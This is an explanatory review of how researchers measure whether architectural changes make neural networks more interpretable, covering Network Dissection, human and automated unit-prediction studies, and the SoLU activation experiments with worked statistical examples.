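# Measuring how much interpretability an architectural change buys

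## What does it mean for one architecture to be more interpretable than another?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and the network can work well without anyone understanding them. Most interpretability researchers analyse networks that have already been trained. Others first change the architecture or the training to try to make the network easier to analyse. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this interpretability-by-design. They use the term only for structural constraints, such as forcing most weights to zero, and separately discuss networks that must pass their computation through a list of concepts people chose in advance.

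Researchers who make either kind of change claim that people can understand the altered network better than the ordinary one. They can't measure understanding directly, so they measure something they expect to correlate with it, and their conclusion depends heavily on which measure they choose.

### The parts of a network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers (a vector) by weights learned in training, then applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The layer's outputs for a given input are its activations, and each coordinate is a unit, or neuron. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a unit is a channel, which applies one small filter at every position in the image.

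Today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The components that add to it are attention heads and feedforward layers, also called MLPs. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the positions it can draw on and adds a weighted mixture of their contents. A feedforward layer works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units, applies the nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back into the stream. Because every component only adds, the residual stream at any depth equals the initial token vector plus everything added so far. Barez and colleagues count this additive structure among the properties that make transformers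 convenient to decompose.

LayerNorm rescales a vector of activations to a standard size, so it gives the same output for a vector and for a copy of that vector shrunk to a tenth. An activation that looks negligible before LayerNorm can therefore be full-sized after it, and an interpretability measure that excludes small activations will then miss something the network uses.

Counting interpretable units is also meaningful only in feedforward layers and convolutional channels. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that asking whether a single unit is interpretable only makes sense if something in the architecture singles out the coordinate axes. In a feedforward layer, the nonlinear function does this because it acts on each coordinate separately. Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream, so one could rotate all its vectors, adjust the neighbouring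 weights to match, and have the same network with entirely different "units".

### Units that respond to several things

Ideally, each unit in a network would stand for one feature. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether in one unit or across many. This definition is loose. Elhage and colleagues tried several versions and settled, without much confidence, on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit. They concede that this is slightly circular. Real networks therefore have no agreed list of features to check a count against.

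A unit that responds to one feature is monosemantic. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a unit that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. This unit probably represents several unrelated features rather than one feature common to all three.

The leading explanation for why training would produce this is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have units by letting features share units. For example, a single unit h can store two features, each either absent (0) or present (1), as h = f₁ − f₂. Its value is 1 if only the first feature is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. A later layer can recover the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This fails only when both features are present,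 because they cancel, making h 0 and the readout 0 for each.

If each feature appears on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both appear together on 0.25% of inputs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the general case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If each feature is present with probability p, the shared unit has a total expected squared error of 2p², while a unit that stores the first feature perfectly and treats the second as always absent has an error of p. At 5%, these errors are 0.005 and 0.05, so sharing has a tenth of the error, and it has the lower error for any p below one half. This advantage depends on the nonlinear readout. The best linear readout of h captures only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, so a researcher who looks for features with a linear test may wrongly conclude that one is missing.

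Small networks learn such codes on their own. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were common, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% they stored all five in a pentagon. These were toy models trained on synthetic data, and the researchers say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

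Units can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two features sit on two separate units, and the whole code is then rotated by 45 degrees. The first feature alone now moves both units by 0.71, and so does the second, with one sign reversed. Both units have become polysemantic, but the two feature directions are still at right angles, and rotating back loses nothing. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, without reference to units. A count of monosemantic units measures how well features line up with the axes, so an architectural change might raise that count merely by turning features onto the axes, without reducing the number of features crowded into the layer.

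### Circuits, ablations and sparse autoencoders

Knowing what each unit responds to does not explain how a network gets from input to output, so researchers also look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's nodes and edges that is claimed to carry out one behaviour. The nodes may be attention heads, whole layers, single units or features, and an edge carries the output of one node to another.

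The standard example of a circuit, which Barez and colleagues retell, consists of two attention heads and the link between them, which together continue repeated text. Given the sequence A B C A B, a transformer should predict C. In a two-layer transformer made only of attention heads, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also contains information about B. A head in the second layer, working at the final B, gives most of its weight to the position with that information and raises the probability of C.

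Researchers check such a claim by ablation, which means replacing a node's activation with zero, with its average, or with its value on some other input. A circuit is necessary if ablating it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Barez and colleagues express sufficiency as a ratio. If a model scores 90 on a task, and 72 with everything outside the circuit ablated, the circuit's sufficiency is 0.8. They report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour. The size of a circuit therefore means little by itself, because researchers can get a smaller circuit by accepting a lower score.

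The main alternative to redesigning a network is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its activations, which leaves the network itself unchanged. The SAE is a separate network that represents each activation vector with a few active features from a large dictionary, which usually has several times as many features as the vector has dimensions. It is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately, with a penalty or limit that keeps the number of active features low.

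An SAE can reconstruct activations well enough to preserve the model's behaviour and still misdescribe how the model computes. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The lowest is that some decoder can predict the feature from the activations better than chance. The fourth is that substituting the reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour. The highest is that an account in terms of features predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to. Evidence for one level does not automatically support another, and the same caution applies to measures of a whole architecture.

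### The form of the claim

Every claim that an architecture is more interpretable has the same five parts: an altered model, a baseline, something held equal between them, a measure, and a difference in that measure. In *Softmax Linear Units*, for instance, the altered model has a new activation function called SoLU, the baseline is the same transformer without it, the two have roughly equal loss (the average error that training reduces), and the measure is the share of units that blinded raters could explain. Work on weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero, has the same five parts but uses circuit size as the measure.

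When comparing the interpretability of two architectures, it is easiest to neglect what the comparison holds equal. Elhage and colleagues point out in the SoLU paper that one could replace any neural network with a linear regression, which is highly interpretable but would probably perform very badly. A linear regression has one weight per input, so a person can follow its entire computation, and it would beat any transformer on almost every measure of simplicity. A network that gives the same answer to every input is simpler still and needs no circuit at all. An architecture can always look simpler by computing less, so a gain in interpretability reported without its effect on performance is close to uninformative.

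The SoLU paper acknowledges that a small loss of performance may be worth a large gain in understanding, but argues that companies are unlikely to agree. The largest language models already cost millions of dollars to train in 2022, so a developer who adopted a less efficient design would have to spend millions more to get an equally good model.

A matched comparison makes the altered model and its baseline equal in a stated respect, such as width or loss, and that choice changes the question the comparison answers. At equal width (the same number of units per layer), the altered model may have a higher loss and look simpler partly because it has learned less. At equal loss, it may instead need more units or more computing power. Comparisons of circuits need equal fidelity as well, for the reason given above. The baseline can also be too weak to support the claim. Barez and colleagues complain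 that many papers never test their method against simple alternatives such as random activations or individual neurons.

### Three levels of evaluation

The most widely useful way to sort measures of interpretability is by how much human judgement goes into them. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. By that definition, whether a model is interpretable depends on who needs to understand it and for what purpose. For example, a doctor at a bedside has seconds to understand the reason for a single decision, while a scientist may have days and want the general pattern. (The section "Is interpretability one quantity that can be optimized?" covers whether one number could serve both.) Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that evaluation at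 the time relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation instead.

Application-grounded evaluation has real people do the real task with the system. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the researcher checks whether they make fewer errors or find new facts. The natural baseline is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. These experiments are slow and expensive, but they directly test whether the system serves its purpose.

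Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they say what change to the input would produce a different output.

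Functionally grounded evaluation replaces human experiments with a proxy metric, a quantity that is easy to compute and stands in for human understanding, such as the number of nonzero weights or the depth of a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the proxy or the class of models is a good one. They also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. Without the earlier validation, nobody knows whether a better proxy score helps anyone. Proxies are also hard to compare across kinds of model. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how one would compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (stored typical examples). A change of architecture can raise the same difficulty because it may change the things being counted.

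Their rule is that a claim should match the type of evaluation. Measuring circuit size can show that circuits are smaller, but showing that auditors will find more faults requires an experiment with auditors. The newer framework of Barez and colleagues sorts evaluations along five dimensions, of which only human interpretability requires participants. The other four (attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability and causal validity) test whether an explanation is true of the model. Both kinds of test are necessary because an explanation can be easy to understand without being accurate, and vice versa.

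The table lists the main measures that researchers apply to altered architectures. The level given is the usual one, and some measures straddle two.

| Measure | What it counts | Level | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept matching | Units whose activations coincide with a concept that people have labelled in a dataset | Functionally grounded, with human labels | More units |
| Human rating of units | Share of units whose strong activations a person can explain with one rule | Human-grounded | Higher |
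| Explanation score | How well a written description of a unit predicts its activations on held-out text | Functionally grounded when a language model does the predicting | Higher |
| Circuit size | Nodes or edges in the smallest circuit found that still performs a task | Functionally grounded | Smaller, at equal task performance |
| Faithfulness | How far a circuit or explanation matches what the full model computes, beyond giving the same answers on the test prompts | Functionally grounded | Higher |
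| Clusterability | How cleanly the weights split into groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between | Functionally grounded | Higher |
| Forward simulation | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting the model's output once they have the explanation | Human-grounded | Higher |
| Debugging and auditing | Gain in the share of faults that people find or repair | Application-grounded with real users and tasks, otherwise human-grounded | Higher |

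## Do units that match labelled concepts rank vision models correctly?

Concept matching, the first measure in the table above, also seems to be the first that anyone used to compare whole networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Network Dissection* for convolutional networks that classify images. The usual alternative was for a person to look at the images that activate a unit most and write down what they have in common, which takes too long for networks with thousands of units. Network Dissection labels units automatically and scores a layer's interpretability by the number of different labels its units receive.

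### How Network Dissection scores a unit

The method needs images in which the position of each concept is already known. Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into Broden, which has labels for 1,197 concepts, covering scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image.

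The scoring works as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. Each unit gets its own threshold.
3. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and keep the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the mask and the concept, and divide by the pixels that lie in at least one of them, summing over the dataset. This fraction is the intersection over union, or IoU.
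5. If the unit's highest IoU is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, which is how many different concepts its units detect. Ten units that all detect dogs add one to the score.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels, the concept "lamp" covers 2,000, and 120 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 1,000 + 2,000 − 120 = 2,880 pixels, so the IoU is 120/2,880, or about 0.042, which is enough for the unit to count as a lamp detector. The cut-off is lenient, since only 12% of the unit's mask lies on lamps and the mask covers only 6% of the lamp pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank.

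The 0.5% threshold also restricts which concepts a unit can match. IoU can't exceed the smaller area divided by the larger one, so a mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels can't reach an IoU of 0.04 with a concept that covers more than 12.5% of them, however reliably the unit responds to it.

### The same network with a fifth of the detectors

The previous section described a rotation that makes units polysemantic without losing any information. Bau and colleagues tried this on AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained on Places205, a dataset of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. They applied a random rotation to the activations of the network's last convolutional layer, which has 256 units, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops.

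Later layers can undo the rotation, so the network's outputs stay the same. In an extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

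Two networks that compute the same function can therefore differ fivefold on this measure. Bau and colleagues concluded that researchers have to measure interpretability separately from accuracy. They also took the result as evidence that training tends to align concepts with individual units, since mixtures of units would otherwise have matched concepts just as often. This alignment is useful for reading a network one unit at a time. But the objection in the previous section still applies to the count, because an architecture can score higher merely by aligning its features better with individual units.

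### Which architecture comes first

Bau and colleagues compared architectures by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. ResNet-152 came first, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet-161, which came second. Both studies suggest that deeper networks are more interpretable, but these five designs also differ in layer width and in how their layers connect, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of depth.

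Zhou and colleagues also divided each network's count by the number of units in the layer, and VGG ranked first by this ratio. The two measures can disagree when layers differ in width. For example, a layer with 2,000 units that match 300 concepts has a higher count than a layer with 500 units that match 150, but it has only about one concept for every seven units, compared with about one for every three in the narrower layer. Zhou and colleagues preferred the count because it better reflects the diversity and coverage of the concepts. That is reasonable if the aim is to know how many recognisable things a layer represents. The ratio is a better guide for someone who has to explain the whole layer, because they will care more about how much of it remains unexplained, though, like the count, it penalises duplicate detectors.

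Width affects the two scores differently. Bau and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units. The number of unique detectors rose considerably, and accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points. They also replaced the layers above it with a simpler output stage, so the added width may not explain the whole increase. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not add significantly more concepts. If the number of unique detectors stays flat while the layer grows from 768 to 2,048 units, the ratio of unique detectors to units falls by more than 60%.

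Bau and colleagues' experiments on training methods are better matched because every network was an AlexNet trained on Places205. Three networks that differed only in their random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors and an accuracy of about 50.0%. A network trained without dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors, and its accuracy was 49.2%. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations using their average and spread over a batch of images, raised accuracy to 50.5% but substantially reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that it makes it easy for the network to rotate its features during training, with an effect like that of their random rotation. ResNet and DenseNet both use batch normalization and still rank highest by number of detectors, so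 something else about them must outweigh its effect.

Training data also affects the count. The same architecture had more unique detectors when trained on scenes than when trained on ImageNet, whose photographs each show mainly one object. Bau and colleagues point out that a scene contains many objects, so detecting more of them can help a network classify scenes. Their counting rule may add to the difference, because it counts all units that detect the same concept as one unique detector. When Zhou and colleagues retrained a scene network on ImageNet, several of its units became dog detectors, which would count only once under this rule.

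Frankle and Bau used the same count in 2019 to study weight pruning. In ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, the number of matched concepts stayed about the same until they had removed more than 90% of the weights, which was also roughly where accuracy began to fall. Removing most of the weights did no harm by this measure, but it also brought no gain. (The section "Do modular weights mean separate functions?" covers pruned vision transformers.)

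### Units that match nothing, or match only at their peak

Network Dissection gives a unit no credit for responding to something that Broden has no label for, so a network whose units detect patterns without a common name will score worse than it should. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their own human evaluation supports it. Crowdworkers looked at the image patches that most activated each unit of an AlexNet and judged whether a given phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, people had found a valid description for 194 of the 256 units. For those units, the crowdworkers accepted 71% of the labels from Network Dissection and 91% of the descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Even in the last layer, they accepted only 39% of the automatic labels for texture units, compared with 96% of the human ones.

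Looking only at strong activations causes the opposite error. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's influence those activations account for by setting each unit in a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recording the change in accuracy and loss on every test image. The 0.2% of images that activated a unit most accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect on average. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. Network Dissection selects the top 0.5% of positions rather than images, but Oikarinen and Weng argue that it has a similar problem.

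One unit activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. A method that labels units by their highest activations alone would miss the animals, so it could count this polysemantic unit as a detector for a single concept.

Several later methods do without the fixed list of labels, and *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) compares them. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to compare a unit's activations with any list of concepts the user supplies. MILAN writes free-form descriptions, using a model trained on crowdworkers' descriptions of 20,000 units. Bai and colleagues' own method captions the images that most activate a unit, then uses a language model to summarise the captions into candidate descriptions. It generates new images from each candidate and keeps the candidate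 whose images best activate the unit. Raters chose this method's descriptions as the best more than twice as often as those of the strongest competitor.

These methods still rely on strong activations. MILAN uses a unit's top 15 images, which by Oikarinen and Weng's estimate account for about 0.26% of its effect. Free descriptions also make architectures harder to compare, because a system that can describe any unit gives every network the same share of described units. Researchers then need to score how good each description is, which the section "Can a language model do the rating?" discusses.

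### Asking people to predict the unit

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used no labels in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. For each unit, one side of the screen showed participants nine images that activate it strongly, and the other side showed nine that activate it least. Two new images appeared in the middle, and participants chose the one they thought would activate the unit more. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%. In the terms of the previous section, this is human-grounded evaluation, a version of forward simulation applied to one unit at a time.

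They tested nine models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network with 89 million. The others included wider and deeper convolutional networks and a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and processes them as tokens. To test the effect of training data, they compared models trained on about 1 million ImageNet pictures with models of the same design that had first trained on 400 million captioned images. They also included a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to fool a network.

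The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model, across many layers, and 30 people judged each unit. They collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 crowdworkers, and 76,000 of the responses passed all the quality checks. The dataset they released covers 767 units.

All nine models scored around 80%, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. Larger models, more data, newer architectures and different training schemes did not make units easier to predict. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Zimmermann and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference of 10 percentage points would matter in practice, and they tested enough units to detect a difference of that size, so the experiment is good evidence against large gains but weaker evidence against small ones.

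The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was a partial exception. In a second condition, where the example images were synthetic pictures generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible, it did substantially better than the ordinary ResNet-50, though people still learned more from real photographs.

The scores of 80% also depended on an easy test, in which the two new images were normally among those in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for two of the models with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell close to chance. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy to predict at less extreme activations. Seeing a unit's strongest activations taught people little about the rest of its behaviour, which fits what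 Oikarinen and Weng found by ablation.

### Replacing the participants with a similarity model

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running human experiments of this kind on every unit in GoogLeNet alone would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore automated the task with DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to people.

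Call the strongly activating examples E⁺ and the weakly activating ones E⁻, and let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new image q and a set of examples. The automatic judge calculates how much more the strongly activating image q⁺ resembles E⁺ than E⁻, and subtracts the same quantity for the weakly activating image q⁻:

D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

The probability of a correct answer is σ(αD), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and α sets the judge's confidence. The researchers fitted α on 5% of the units that people had rated. A unit's machine interpretability score is the probability of a correct answer averaged over 20 such tasks.

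The score closely matched the human results, with a correlation of 0.98 across models and 0.80 across individual units. The researchers estimated that noise in the human data limited the correlation across units to 0.82. They also tested the score's predictions in a new experiment with 236 participants, a more direct check against people than most proxy metrics in this field have had. From the units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that nobody had yet tested, they picked those with the highest and lowest machine scores. People found the high-scoring units easier than randomly chosen ones, and the low-scoring units harder.

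The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Models that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. In the 2023 experiment, accuracy and interpretability had seemed unrelated when people saw real photographs, but that experiment included only nine models, which is too few to reveal a trend this strong.

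Most of the variation came from the least interpretable units. The best units scored around 0.95 in almost every model, while some models had a second cluster of units just above chance. Two models can therefore have similar averages even if every unit is fairly readable in one and a large minority are unreadable in the other.

Zimmermann and colleagues also found higher scores in wider layers, which would be expected if wider layers need less superposition. They warn, however, that width is correlated with other properties such as depth. In a small exploratory test, features from two kinds of SAE did not score systematically better than the original units.

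Other automatic measures score different aspects of interpretability separately. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores how clearly a feature's example images share a theme, how many distinct themes they contain, how similar features are to each other, and how redundant a set of features is. Scores like these would show whether the units in a layer with many readable units mostly duplicate each other.

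### A control that undoes the ranking

An automatic judge that closely imitates people will also reproduce the effects of any flaw in the task they were given. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a participant can answer correctly without knowing what activates a unit, by noticing which of the two new images looks like the weakly activating examples and choosing the other.

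To measure how often this works, they replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it responds to. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. In the original study, accuracy was 83% for the ResNet and 80% for the transformer. The ResNet's original score is 23 points above its new baseline and the transformer's is 26 or 27 points above its own, which reverses their order.

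The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. Subtraction counts a point gained above the ResNet's 60% the same as a point gained above the transformer's 53.6%, although the ResNet has less room to improve. The usual correction for guessing divides the gain by that room, which gives 23/40 for the ResNet and 26.4/46.4 for the transformer, both about 57%. The control is therefore good evidence that the forced-choice task can't rank these two models, but much weaker evidence that the transformer is more interpretable.

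Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks without a wrong option to eliminate. In one, participants studied examples of a feature and clicked where they expected it to appear in a new image. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The researchers scored these descriptions by how well they matched the example images and how much participants agreed with each other. They also replaced units with SAE features, so a model no longer scored lower merely because its features didn't align with its units.

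The study compared six vision transformers. Two of them, the small ViT-S and the standard-size ViT-B, learned to classify labelled ImageNet pictures. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

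On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the standard-size classifier scored 86. CLIP and DINOv3 scored just under 80, and DINOv2 and SigLIP about 71. The classifier also beat all four foundation models on both measures of description quality. Performance on other tasks did not predict the scores, though with six models only a very strong correlation would show up. Features active in a small, well-defined part of the image tended to be more interpretable.

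Participants were most confident when describing features from DINOv2, although this model came last on both clicking and agreement between descriptions. Ranking the models by how well people said they understood the features would have put DINOv2 first.

This experiment mainly compares differences in training, because the four foundation models and the standard-size classifier share essentially the same architecture. The results also depend on the SAEs, because Colin and colleagues trained a separate one for each model and tested only features that mattered for classifying ImageNet pictures. The two supervised models, unlike the foundation models, had trained directly on that task.

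### Why the measures disagree

The table shows how the leading model changes with the measure.

| Measure | What researchers scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unique detectors | Last convolutional layer, five architectures | ResNet first, AlexNet last |
| Unique detectors divided by units | The same layers | VGG first |
| Forced choice by people | Random units from many layers, nine models | Little difference, and no newer model beats GoogLeNet |
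| Machine interpretability score | Over 70 million units, 835 models | GoogLeNet first |
| Clicking and describing | SAE features from the final representation, six vision transformers | The standard-size supervised model beats all four foundation models |

Some of this disagreement is expected, because the measures measure different things. The number of unique detectors reflects the range of concepts in a layer, so a wide layer can have a high count even if most of its units match no concept. The forced-choice score is an average over units, so it falls if a network adds units that nobody can interpret, but not if a hundred units all detect the same thing.

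Simple features also affect the scores differently. A unit that responds to blue is very easy to predict in a forced-choice task, but Broden has only eleven colours, so colour detectors can add at most eleven to the number of unique detectors. This probably explains why, in Zimmermann and colleagues' 2024 study, a ResNet-50's machine score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that networks first learn colours and simple shapes, and later replace them with complex features that are harder to recognise. In the AlexNet that Bau and colleagues followed through training, object and part detectors only began to appear after about 10,000 batches of 256 images, or roughly one pass through its data. The networks and datasets differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the machine score seems to peak at about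 the time object detectors start to emerge.

The tasks also demand different levels of precision. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Nearly all of its top images will show birds, so a participant who believes the unit detects birds will usually pick the right image. Network Dissection checks where in the image the unit is active, so it can distinguish feathers from the rest of the bird, but only if someone has labelled the feathers.

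The measures even give conflicting results on whether better networks are easier to understand. Bau and colleagues found that networks with more unique object detectors tended to do better when reused to recognise human actions, whereas the machine score falls as ImageNet accuracy rises. But their networks formed two clusters, with those trained on human labels having more object detectors and higher accuracy than those trained without labels. Much of the positive correlation may come from the gap between the clusters, in which case it is weak evidence about whether one supervised architecture is more interpretable than another.

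Crowdworkers in the Network Dissection studies judged whether the labels were accurate. The studies did not test whether people understand a network better when it has more detectors, which is what a ranking by detectors implies. Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people could predict units, and found no advantage for ResNet or DenseNet, the two architectures with the most detectors.

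## How many neurons can a person explain at a glance?

Network Dissection relies on images whose contents someone has labelled. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic used a simpler method to test SoLU, the activation function mentioned in the first section, in language models. They read the passages that most activated a unit and judged whether one rule explained them. SoLU was meant to make units easier to interpret, whereas the vision models in the previous section were mostly designed for accuracy.

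### How SoLU makes units compete

The activation function in a transformer's feedforward layer normally acts on each unit separately. A common choice, GeLU, roughly multiplies each value x by sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which depends on every unit in the layer:

SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

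The softmax values always add up to 1, so one unit can only get a larger share if others get less. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with vectors of four units:

- SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (2, 0, 2, 0)
- SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0)
- SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) ≈ (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

In the first example, exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(1) about 2.7, so the softmax is 0.48 for each large value and 0.02 for each small one. The large values lose about half their size and the small ones nearly all of it. The other two examples compare a feature on one unit, which keeps almost all of its size, with a feature spread over four, which shrinks to a quarter. Training should therefore favour putting each feature on its own unit.

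SoLU alone made the models perform noticeably worse, so the researchers added an extra LayerNorm directly after it, which restored performance. (The section "What must be held equal, and what does the gain cost?" gives the figures.) All the rated SoLU models had this extra LayerNorm, but the raters looked at activations taken before it.

### The rating experiment

Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of transformers with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion weights. One model in each pair had SoLU and the extra LayerNorm, and the other had neither. Both had the same width and training settings, and their losses were roughly equal.

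Three of the researchers rated 60 randomly chosen units from each model, without knowing which model a unit came from. For each unit, the rater saw about 20 passages, each a few paragraphs long, in which the unit was strongly active, with shades of red showing how active it was on each token. The rater had one or two minutes to look for a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music. If one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations, the unit counted as interpretable.

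This procedure measures whether a unit quickly suggests a plausible explanation, which may be wrong. Every passage contained a strong activation, so raters rarely saw text that fitted their explanation but left the unit inactive. A unit that responds to only a few kinds of phrase about music could easily look like a general music unit. Raters could also miss a correct explanation that takes more than two minutes to find.

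In the models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of units were interpretable without SoLU and about 60% with it. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33% and 42%.

The extra LayerNorm might have caused some of this gain, so the researchers also trained a 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but without SoLU. Its share was about halfway between those of the other two 16-layer models. Including this model, the researchers rated 660 units in total.

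### How much of the gain could be chance?

Each model has thousands of units or more, and a different sample of 60 would have given a somewhat different share. If the ratings are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, each based on n units, is approximately

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For the 64-layer models, the interpretable shares are 0.33 without SoLU and 0.42 with it, based on 60 units from each model. The standard error of the difference is 0.088, which gives a margin of about plus or minus 17 percentage points. The 9-point gain, about 25 interpretable units instead of 20, is within that margin, so it can't be distinguished from zero. Pooling the four smaller sizes gives 240 units with SoLU and 240 without, which halves the margin.

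| Comparison | Shares | Difference, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU against baseline, four smaller sizes pooled | 60% and 35% | 25 | 16 to 34 |
| SoLU against baseline, one of those sizes alone | 60% and 35% | 25 | 8 to 42 |
| SoLU against baseline, 64 layers | 42% and 33% | 9 | −8 to 26 |
| Extra LayerNorm only against baseline, 16 layers | About 47% and 35% | About 12 | −5 to 30 |

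The pooled gain is clearly larger than sampling error. The share for the control with only the LayerNorm is equally close to the baseline's and the full SoLU model's, and too close to distinguish from either. The LayerNorm may therefore account for almost none of the gain or for most of it.

Elhage and colleagues describe a sharp transition at around 50 billion weights, but the evidence that the gain shrinks is also fairly weak. The gain fell from 25 points to 9, and that 16-point drop is smaller than its margin of error of about 19 points. The evidence that fewer SoLU units were interpretable in the largest model is stronger, since the 18-point fall from 60% to 42% exceeds its margin of 14 points.

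One explanation the researchers suggest is that larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which people can't recognise in two minutes. If so, the baseline's share should also have fallen, but it barely changed, although a sample of 60 could miss a modest fall. The larger models also differed in that they ran on several processors at once, and their units competed only with others on the same processor. Informal experiments suggested that this made little difference.

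The researchers trained one pair of models at each size, so these intervals describe only those models and leave out variation between training runs. The gain appeared in four separately trained pairs, so it is unlikely to have come from one lucky run.

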